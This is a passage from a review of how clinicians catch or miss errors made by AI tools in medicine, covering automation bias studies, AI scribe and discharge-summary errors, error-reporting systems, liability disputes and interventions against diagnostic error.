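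One layer of checking can also weaken another. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. If the AI missed 10% of all cancers, a hospital that had tested the software and the readers separately would expect 2.9% of cancers to get past both (10% × 29%). The real figure would be 6.1% (10% × 61%). The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, so the effect in ordinary screening could be smaller.

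In the dizziness case, the decision support software was not an independent check on the scribe's omission, because it worked from the scribe's note and so lacked the same information.

### Errors in messages, notes and discharge papers

In simulations where physicians answered patients' messages with the help of an AI draft that contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed the error, according to Raj Ratwani in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Ratwani directs the MedStar research centre where Biro, Hose and their colleagues classified scribes' errors. He doesn't blame the physicians, since people are generally bad at watching for something that rarely happens.

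A trial in a children's emergency department suggests that doctors catch some types of AI error more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children to discharge papers made from a standard template or drafted by an LLM. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Most wrong expansions are probably more plausible than the Kenyan tool's "female genital circumcision", and so easier to miss.

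The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have thought they were checking carefully. None of the errors left in the final records was serious. With only 58 drafts, though, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

Older software provides two more comparisons. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of recordings that the computer wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and it led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. Reviewers did better with notes that doctors dictated to speech recognition software. According to *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about an eighth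 remained.

| Type of error | Share missed | Cases with an uncaught error if the AI errs in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a drafted message to a patient (simulation) | 75% | 3.0% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation in discharge papers | 73% | 2.9% |
| Wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | about 25% | 1.0% |
| Unsupported statement in discharge papers | 18% | 0.7% |
| Significant error in a dictated note | about 12% | 0.5% |

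The two discharge figures are rough because each is based on only 22 errors. Ratwani's figure also comes from errors that researchers planted, and clinicians in real clinics leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that use of such drafts was only 19.4% among 75 healthcare professionals in New York. They had not necessarily spotted errors in the rest, because the software wrote a draft for every message and 80% of messages got no reply.

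### When the AI suggests a wrong diagnosis

A doctor can check a discharge summary against the patient's record. Checking a suggested diagnosis is harder because the doctor has to work out the answer again. Researchers in this area mostly study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists thought that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

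| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors who knew about AI's faults would still follow it. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

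The physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the second group also got 90.5% of those right, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

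The trial can't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Neither the trial nor the mammogram comparison had a group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any advice. Trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice.

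Doctors also trust wrong advice when they think it comes from a human expert. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whichever label it carried.

### Fluent text and missing facts

When dictation software gets a word wrong, the sentence often makes no sense, which may be why reviewers caught so many of its errors. An LLM's mistakes are usually well written. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which polished summaries led acute-care doctors to trust made-up research findings. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

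*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help people catch mistakes, and sometimes make them trust a wrong answer more.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice them. They are also the most common errors in scribes' notes.

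Another AI model could compare the note with the transcript, but it may have the same weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs for such a checker on pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing (guessing would give 50%). A different design, recalibrated for notes from real products, detected more than the best of the eight, with half the false-alarm rate. It still missed omissions when the note mentioned the same fact somewhere else.

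### Time, and who judges first

Hospitals often buy AI tools to save time, but checking their output takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds up to an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research, based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, suggesting that correcting an AI's reply may take longer than writing one. If a hospital has already filled the time the tool was meant to save with extra appointments, doctors will have to skim the AI's drafts.

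There is less evidence on how much time pressure changes the miss rate. The AI's errors misled Qazi's physicians even though they had over 12 minutes per case. Tiredness may also lead doctors to ignore the AI instead of trusting it too much. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that exhausted emergency doctors stopped clicking on an AI tool towards the end of their shifts. This protects patients from the tool's errors, but they also lose the benefit of its good advice.

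A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming their own may look for reasons to agree with it, so the two judgements would not be independent. Sánchez proposes that doctors list the possible diagnoses before they consult the software, then examine any disagreement, though he says this still needs testing. With an AI scribe, the doctor could similarly jot down the two or three most important facts before opening the draft. If the doctor in the dizziness case had written "sudden, this morning", the gap in the note would have been much easier to see.

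But a doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may hold on to a wrong one when the AI has the right one. Seeing the AI's answer first makes it easier to follow bad advice, so the better order depends partly on whether the doctor or the AI is more often right.

### Do clinicians lose their own skill?

Reviewers can only catch errors that they would recognise unaided, so this safeguard will weaken if doctors get out of practice. The only direct evidence that Sánchez found comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors there, comparing colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

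Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have come to rely on the highlights, but the patients examined without the software after it was introduced may also have differed from those examined before it arrived, and a statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Three months is too short to show whether a decline would continue or whether practice without the software would reverse it. A hospital could watch for the problem by regularly measuring how well its doctors do without AI.

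### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. The article describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and possibly blame if the tool was right. A doctor who is short of time therefore has good reason to accept the AI's judgment.

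Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in their *Lancet* paper *Who's really in the loop?*, calling such oversight more symbolic than real. Some failures are also invisible to a doctor who sees one patient at a time. The doctor can dismiss a false alert but has no warning to review when a system misses a case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

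Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the less pessimistic view that a clinician's review can protect patients if the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene. The doctor in the thyroid example may have the authority to challenge the output but too little time to assess it.

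The best evidence for having clinicians work with AI comes from large trials of image reading. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), which suggests that the lighter workload didn't lead to more missed cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that highlights possible adenomas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

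These results may seem to contradict the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, but much depends on how often the AI is wrong. Those radiologists were right 82.3% of the time with a correct suggestion and 45.5% with a wrong one. Suppose they would have been right 75% of the time without any suggestions. Their accuracy with the AI would then be:

- If 70% of the suggestions are correct, as in the experiment's 40 test cases: 0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5% = 71.3%
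- If 95% are correct: 0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% = 80.5%

The AI makes them worse in the first case and better in the second, with the break-even point at about 80%. The critics are right that doctors are bad at catching the AI's errors, but this doesn't by itself show that patients would be better off without the tool, because it can still improve diagnosis on average.

The screening results also don't show that a doctor and AI together are better than the AI alone, because the Swedish trial had no group in which the AI read the mammograms by itself. In colonoscopy, that comparison isn't possible because the software can't examine anyone without a doctor. Goh and colleagues did test the AI alone in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians and six difficult written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could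 easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A study of discharge notes at a South Korean emergency department found a similar pattern on one measure, completeness. Notes that doctors wrote with an LLM's help scored 4.23 out of 5, better than notes they wrote by themselves (4.03) but worse than the LLM's unedited drafts (4.34), according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The differences are small, and the doctors may have cut some details on purpose.

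*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says such results challenge the long-standing belief that a person with a computer will do better than either alone, but acknowledges that these tests cover only part of clinical practice. In a written case, someone has already asked the patient the right questions and recorded the answers.

A doctor and an AI working together can outperform either one alone only if they make different mistakes and have some way of telling who is right when they disagree. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to help physicians tell when the AI is wrong. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy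 on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three LLMs of different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, whereas an AI's own errors may be ones that the other models would also make and are therefore less likely to flag.

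## How are AI errors reported, and who can learn from them?

A doctor who deletes a false symptom from an AI scribe's draft protects that one patient. But the scribe may be adding false symptoms to notes in other clinics, and its vendor can't fix the fault unless someone reports it. Medicine has several systems for reporting errors, but they capture few diagnostic errors, and AI errors are even easier to miss.

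### How medicine collects reports

Most hospitals have an electronic incident system. Staff who notice a fall, a wrong dose or a near miss fill in a form, and the hospital's safety team decides whether to investigate. If the report isn't shared outside the hospital, other hospitals with the same problem have to discover it for themselves.

In the United States, a hospital can also send reports to a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body that looks for patterns across many hospitals. A 2005 federal law generally prevents lawyers from using what a hospital prepares for its PSO as evidence in a lawsuit. This protection doesn't extend to the patient's record or the scribe's draft. The Washington State Hospital Association's *How Shared Learning Can Improve Diagnostic Safety* describes a PSO in the Northwest that serves hospitals, clinics and laboratories. That PSO made diagnostic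 safety a key focus of its first report on trends.

A PSO can combine reports only if hospitals describe events in the same way. AHRQ's Common Formats provide standard definitions and forms for doing so. AHRQ released a first draft for hospitals in August 2008 but did not publish version 1.0 for diagnosis until its users' guide of May 2022. Bradford, Shahid and colleagues tested a draft with hospitals' quality and safety staff in *Development and Usability Testing of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*. The diagnostic form suits any specialty or place of care, and AHRQ's *Resources Related to Diagnostic Safety and Quality* explains that widespread use would allow national analysis. But its use is voluntary, and someone must first notice the error. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine explains in *Diagnostic Safety Event Reporting* that the form is a tool for describing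 events, not a reporting system.

At a morbidity and mortality conference, the doctors in a department discuss cases that ended in death or complications. They can question the doctor who was involved, so the discussion can reveal more than a report form would. But only the people in the room hear it, it rarely covers near misses, and everyone judges the case already knowing how it ended.

### Why few diagnostic errors get reported

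A missed diagnosis is harder to report than a fall, which happens at a particular time and place and is clear to whoever finds the patient on the floor. The missed diagnosis may come to light weeks later, at another hospital, and the first doctor may never hear about it. A colleague who sees both visits still has to decide whether the first doctor made an error, and even trained reviewers often can't agree on that.

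Incident reports also come mostly from nurses, who are often not the people who make diagnoses. A doctor who reports a missed diagnosis has to criticise their own judgement or a colleague's. "Just culture" policies try to make that safer. But 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* reports that ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of health care and medical technology, warned in 2026 that a culture of blame still discourages reporting. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* ranks the use of AI in diagnosis first among its top ten patient safety concerns for 2026, harm that nobody recognises or reports fifth, and the culture of blame eighth.

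In *Patient Safety*, a statement on the draft diagnostic form, Epner (2021) said that diagnostic safety events are "rarely documented in clinical settings". A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't help when the doctor never learns of the mistake, so hospitals have to look for errors as well as wait for reports. In Healthcare Innovation's *AHRQ Tool to Help Health Systems Learn From Diagnostic Safety Events*, Bradford suggests starting with reviews that hospitals already carry out, such as those of deaths, and looking further back in each case for diagnostic problems. This is cheap but will miss many errors, since only about 13% of harmful diagnostic errors in the Boston study were in patients who died or went to intensive care.

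### What safety leaders hear about AI errors

In August 2026 ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. AI scribes were the tools respondents encountered most often (37%), followed by decision support within electronic records and by LLM assistants or chatbots (31% each).

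These figures aren't error rates, because a respondent who encountered one wrong output counts the same as one who encountered a thousand. With only 124 respondents, the 31% could also easily be off by eight points in either direction. The 35% who were unsure is probably the most informative figure. Doctors at the University of California, Davis, had some concern about roughly a third of the scribe drafts they rated, so a safety leader whose hospital uses scribes and who knows of no errors probably just hasn't heard about them.

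Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's programme for evaluating and governing AI, gave several reasons for this in the Healthcare Innovation article that quoted Ratwani on missed errors. Patients and staff may not know that AI influenced the care. Many early signs of trouble, such as an omission or overreliance on the tool, aren't what people usually think of as incidents. And a software fault can affect many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it, whereas one person's slip may affect one patient.

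Reporting errors also takes time. Suppose a hospital's doctors sign 10,000 AI-drafted notes a month, and 5% of the drafts contain an error that could have done serious harm, about the rate at Davis. If the doctors catch 400 of these 500 errors and an incident form takes five minutes, reporting every error they catch would take 33 hours a month, though each took only seconds to fix. Few doctors would do it. A button in the scribe's software takes less effort, but doctors in Dai and colleagues' study commented on fewer than 1% of encounters even though the app had a comment box.

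### Duke's flag and MedStar's option

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, some of which it built. In March 2026, Economou said Duke was adding a flag to its patient safety reporting system so that staff could mark an event as involving AI or another algorithm. Duke has also opened an inbox for problems that don't concern safety, which goes to the AI governance team. Clinicians who know about AI help review some of the reports and work with the people responsible for the tool to find the cause.

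MedStar Health has a similar option in its own reporting system, and Ratwani, whose research centre is part of MedStar, called it "a weak solution". He expects it to catch little, because staff who notice a problem may blame something other than the AI. In the dizziness case, a colleague might well report a missed stroke but would have no reason to mention the scribe, because the doctor had signed the note.

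Duke's flag has the same weakness, since it relies on the reporter knowing that software was involved. Duke's AI reviewers reduce the problem only if the right reports reach them. A hospital could instead have its computers record whether software was involved, because it should already have a record of which visits used a scribe and which patients' charts the decision support read. The reporter would then only have to describe what went wrong, and a reviewer could judge whether the software mattered.

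Ratwani regards MedStar's option as a stopgap. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools regularly, with a test similar to one from Leapfrog, an American group that rates hospitals. In Leapfrog's test, hospitals enter orders for made-up patients and see whether their software warns about dangerous orders. A similar test for AI scribes could use scripted consultations and would find omissions that no doctor had noticed. It would miss problems its designers hadn't thought to include, so the hospital would still need staff reports.

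### Why one hospital's reports aren't enough

Suppose a new version of a scribe drops the word "no" from one in every 5,000 notes. A hospital with 10,000 notes a month will have two such errors in that time. If staff report 5% of them, the safety team will get one report roughly every ten months and will probably treat it as the doctor's mistake. A hundred such hospitals would together produce ten reports a month, and somebody reading all of them could spot the fault within weeks. But the reports have to name the product and its version, or nobody can tell that they describe the same fault.

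ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI expanded it to include AI explicitly. Anyone in health care can report a suspected AI error for free and in confidence, even if somebody caught it before it affected a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate and tell the person who reported it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI publishes a hazard report with advice and informs the manufacturer, hospitals and regulators.

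ECRI set up the AI pathway because no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. The pathway won't supply those rates either, since nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many outputs the tools produced. But it can connect similar cases from different hospitals, and it covers scribes and chatbots that regulators don't cover. ECRI can't force vendors to hand over their logs. ECRI also runs a patient safety organization, which has collected more than 8 million safety reports with its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. A hospital worried about lawsuits may prefer to report there, because the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports made to such organizations.

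### The official channels

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could do such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices don't have to report, but anyone can do so voluntarily.

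These reports go into a public database that works poorly for AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), but another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system can't properly assess their safety. The FDA designed the system for devices that break or malfunction, but an AI tool can work as intended and still become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

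Many of the newer tools never appear in the database, because the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. AI scribes that only draft notes generally don't meet it, and neither do general-purpose chatbots whose makers don't sell them for diagnosis. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) adds that decision-support software can also be exempt if it doesn't analyse images or signals and, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption therefore relies on the clinician's review, which often fails to catch errors.

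The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. A new framework for devices would not cover scribes and chatbots that aren't devices.

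In the UK, both patients and staff can report problems with medical devices, including software, through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A tool that only transcribes speech usually isn't a device, but under NHS England guidance, one that summarises a consultation probably is. Annie, the tool behind the false diabetes diagnosis, was a registered device, so the patient or his doctors could have reported it.

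The Health Services Safety Investigations Body can look into care in England, whatever software is involved. It doesn't assign blame, and the law protects what witnesses tell it. But it studies a few broad topics and can't investigate every incident. The investigation it opened in August 2026 covers scribes in hospitals, so it excludes a case like Annie's, which happened in a family doctor's practice.

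European Union law also requires device manufacturers to report most serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly became seriously ill. Incidents that might have led to such harm count as well, so the rule covers some near misses. The EU's AI Act separately requires reports on high-risk AI, but for medical devices this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and the device rules cover the rest. A tool that only transcribes probably falls outside both laws.

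In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals and technology companies, also issued voluntary guidance on AI for American hospitals. It recommends that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially, with identities removed, for example through a PSO. The guidance applies to scribes and chatbots as well as devices.

| Channel | Who must report | AI tools outside it |
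|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Most scribes, general chatbots, some decision support |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Manufacturers; anyone else may | Plain transcription, general chatbots |
| Safety investigations body (England) | Nobody; it chooses its topics | None by type, but it can study only a few |
| EU device rules | Manufacturers | Software that isn't a medical device |
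| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | None by type |
| ECRI's network | Nobody | None by type |

If the dizziness case happened in the United States, the FDA would probably receive no report about the scribe. It might receive one about the decision support if that counted as a device, but the ranking was reasonable given the note. A PSO or ECRI could receive a full account if someone at the hospital had worked out what happened and chose to report it.

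### Who pays, and who speaks up

A doctor who reports signing off on an AI's mistake may be creating evidence of their own negligence, so people's willingness to report depends partly on who would have to pay if the patient sued.

Contracts often favour the vendor. Ratwani says vendors of electronic health records typically have a hold-harmless clause that leaves the hospital with the liability. He sees the same thing happening with AI and would like hospitals and vendors to share responsibility. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. A clinician's review can therefore shield the vendor from liability even when it does little to keep the patient safe.

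In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that use clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses from claims. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the association argues that physicians shouldn't be the barrier between clinical AI and harm when so much of how it is built and installed is beyond their control.

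In November the association also called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its errors. In one of the association's examples, which resembles the dizziness case, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete data, and the physician may have no way to check what data the AI received. In the dizziness case, though, the doctor had heard the patient and could have noticed what was missing.

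Such a law could make doctors more open, because they would benefit from showing that the AI was at fault. But much depends on the words "as intended". If a scribe's instructions require doctors to read every draft, a doctor who admitted to skimming one would lose the protection. Doctors with less to fear from a lawsuit might also check less carefully. Vendors, who would have more to lose, might be slower to share their logs. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are already finding that companies which design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does, so some of this shift in liability may happen without new laws.

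### Blame from the public

Hospitals also have to think about how patients will react. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible a hospital was when care went wrong, and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. In the first study, 299 people, nearly all British, held the hospital most responsible when an AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a physician and an AI had worked together (5.10) and least when a physician had acted alone (4.67). The gap between the highest and lowest ratings is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a study of this kind.

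The second study, with 602 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of acting:

| Who was involved | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Both, autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Both, sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Both, interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
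| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly reduced the blame, to about the level for a physician alone. The Institute of Metabolic Science in Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, describes the difference as between physicians who actively work with the AI and those who simply rely on it. With interactive collaboration, the rating for legal action fell from 4.62 to 4.09, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). In sequential collaboration, the physician and the AI presumably take turns, which sounds more like a doctor signing a scribe's draft. It made no clear difference to any of the three ratings.

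People who imagine suing a hospital may not sue in real life, and the experiment didn't test what hospitals do in response. But if people blame a hospital more for an error when they hear that AI was involved, the hospital has a reason not to mention the AI when it explains the error to the patient. The patient is then less likely to find out who is responsible. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a 2026 review, found that patients already don't know whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be responsible for an AI's mistake, and that they want a way to object and have errors corrected.

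By keeping quiet, the hospital would also lose useful reports from patients. The man with the false diabetes diagnosis was himself able to trace it to Annie because the entry in his records named the tool. The patient in the dizziness case knows that the dizziness came on suddenly, and could quickly spot the omission if the hospital showed them the note and told them that software had drafted it.

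## Which measures reduce errors, in clinicians and in AI?

A clinician's final check misses many AI errors, so hospitals also need ways to prevent errors or find them sooner. Several have been tried with clinicians, including training against bias, checklists, feedback, second opinions and electronic searches for results that nobody followed up. Few have been tested well. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019) screened 2,431 articles and found 26 studies of such measures with real patients. Only nine were randomised trials, and six of those reported a benefit. Much of the other research tests doctors on written cases, and better scores on those do not necessarily benefit patients.

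### Training doctors to resist bias

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a reminder called SLOW. After each of ten written cases, doctors and medical students had to ask themselves whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for a group without the reminder. The trial was weak because about three-quarters of the people who started it dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 instead of the planned 168. The reminder also didn't make people noticeably slower. In separate interviews, doctors liked it and felt that it improved their thinking, so a hospital that judged it by doctors' opinions would have thought it worked.

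Teaching doctors about the diseases themselves has shown more promise. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had 91 trainees in Brazil study written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The trainees listed the findings that distinguish similar diseases and compared their lists with experts' lists. A week later, they saw a case meant to bring one particular disease to mind, and then diagnosed six new cases, half of which resembled it but had other causes. A score of 1 means that every diagnosis was correct:

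| | After a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases they had studied | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Diseases they hadn't studied | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading case lowered scores only for diseases that the trainees hadn't studied. This supports Geoffrey Norman's view that knowledge matters more than watching one's own thinking, at least for this bias. However, the protection covered only one group of diseases, and the experiment tested it just on paper and after a week.

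Other results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which training against bias helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children from written cases, and another in which it didn't help medical students with computer-based cases. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is making it reason for longer or argue against its first answer, and the evidence for that is also mixed.

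### Checklists, prompts and fixed rules

Some checklists suggest diagnoses that a doctor may have forgotten, but they can only remind the doctor of the diseases they list. In *Diagnostic Errors: Association with level of expertise*, trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery made about as many errors on written cases with such a checklist as without one (p = 0.56). In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave some of 90 medical students a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list helped more in some cases than in others.

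Other checklists help doctors verify a diagnosis. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* reports that in earlier experiments, which also measured test performance, doctors at every level of experience made fewer errors reading electrocardiograms when they rechecked them with a checklist.

For an LLM, the closest thing to a checklist is the prompt, the written instructions it receives with each case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt for the second version of AI Consult, the AI tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. The prompt summarises clinical guidelines and gives examples of what should set off an alert, such as missing vital signs, and what shouldn't. At first the tool also flagged every gap in a patient's history, which was reasonable but more than busy clinicians could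 deal with, so Penda relaxed that instruction. The CREOLA experiments with AI-written notes also showed that changing a prompt can remove or add many errors.

An LLM can fail to follow an instruction, just as a doctor can skip a line on a checklist. Software that applies a fixed rule is more predictable. Before Penda used LLMs, it built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. Within a year, its clinicians followed national guidelines over 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%, although other improvements at the clinics contributed. The trees couldn't help with the many conditions they didn't cover.

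Fixed calculations have also worked with real patients elsewhere. Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues include a controlled study of more than 10,000 emergency patients, in which a machine printed the estimated probability of a heart problem on each heart tracing. With this estimate, doctors admitted fewer patients without the problem and just as many who needed to be in hospital.

### Feedback and retraining

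Emergency doctors who misread an X-ray may never find out. At one American hospital, radiologists checked the emergency doctors' readings within 12 hours, and the two groups met monthly to discuss common mistakes. The study covered more than 115,000 X-rays between 1993 and 1999, and Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues report that error rates fell significantly. In Sweden, local doctors missed fewer cases of bleeding around the brain after neurologists held seminars for them and followed up their cases. Neither study was randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the improvements.

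An AI tool improves after feedback only if somebody changes it. One way is to retrain the model on corrected examples, which adjusts its internal settings. A hospital that uses another company's general-purpose model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt, add fixed rules or give the model different information.

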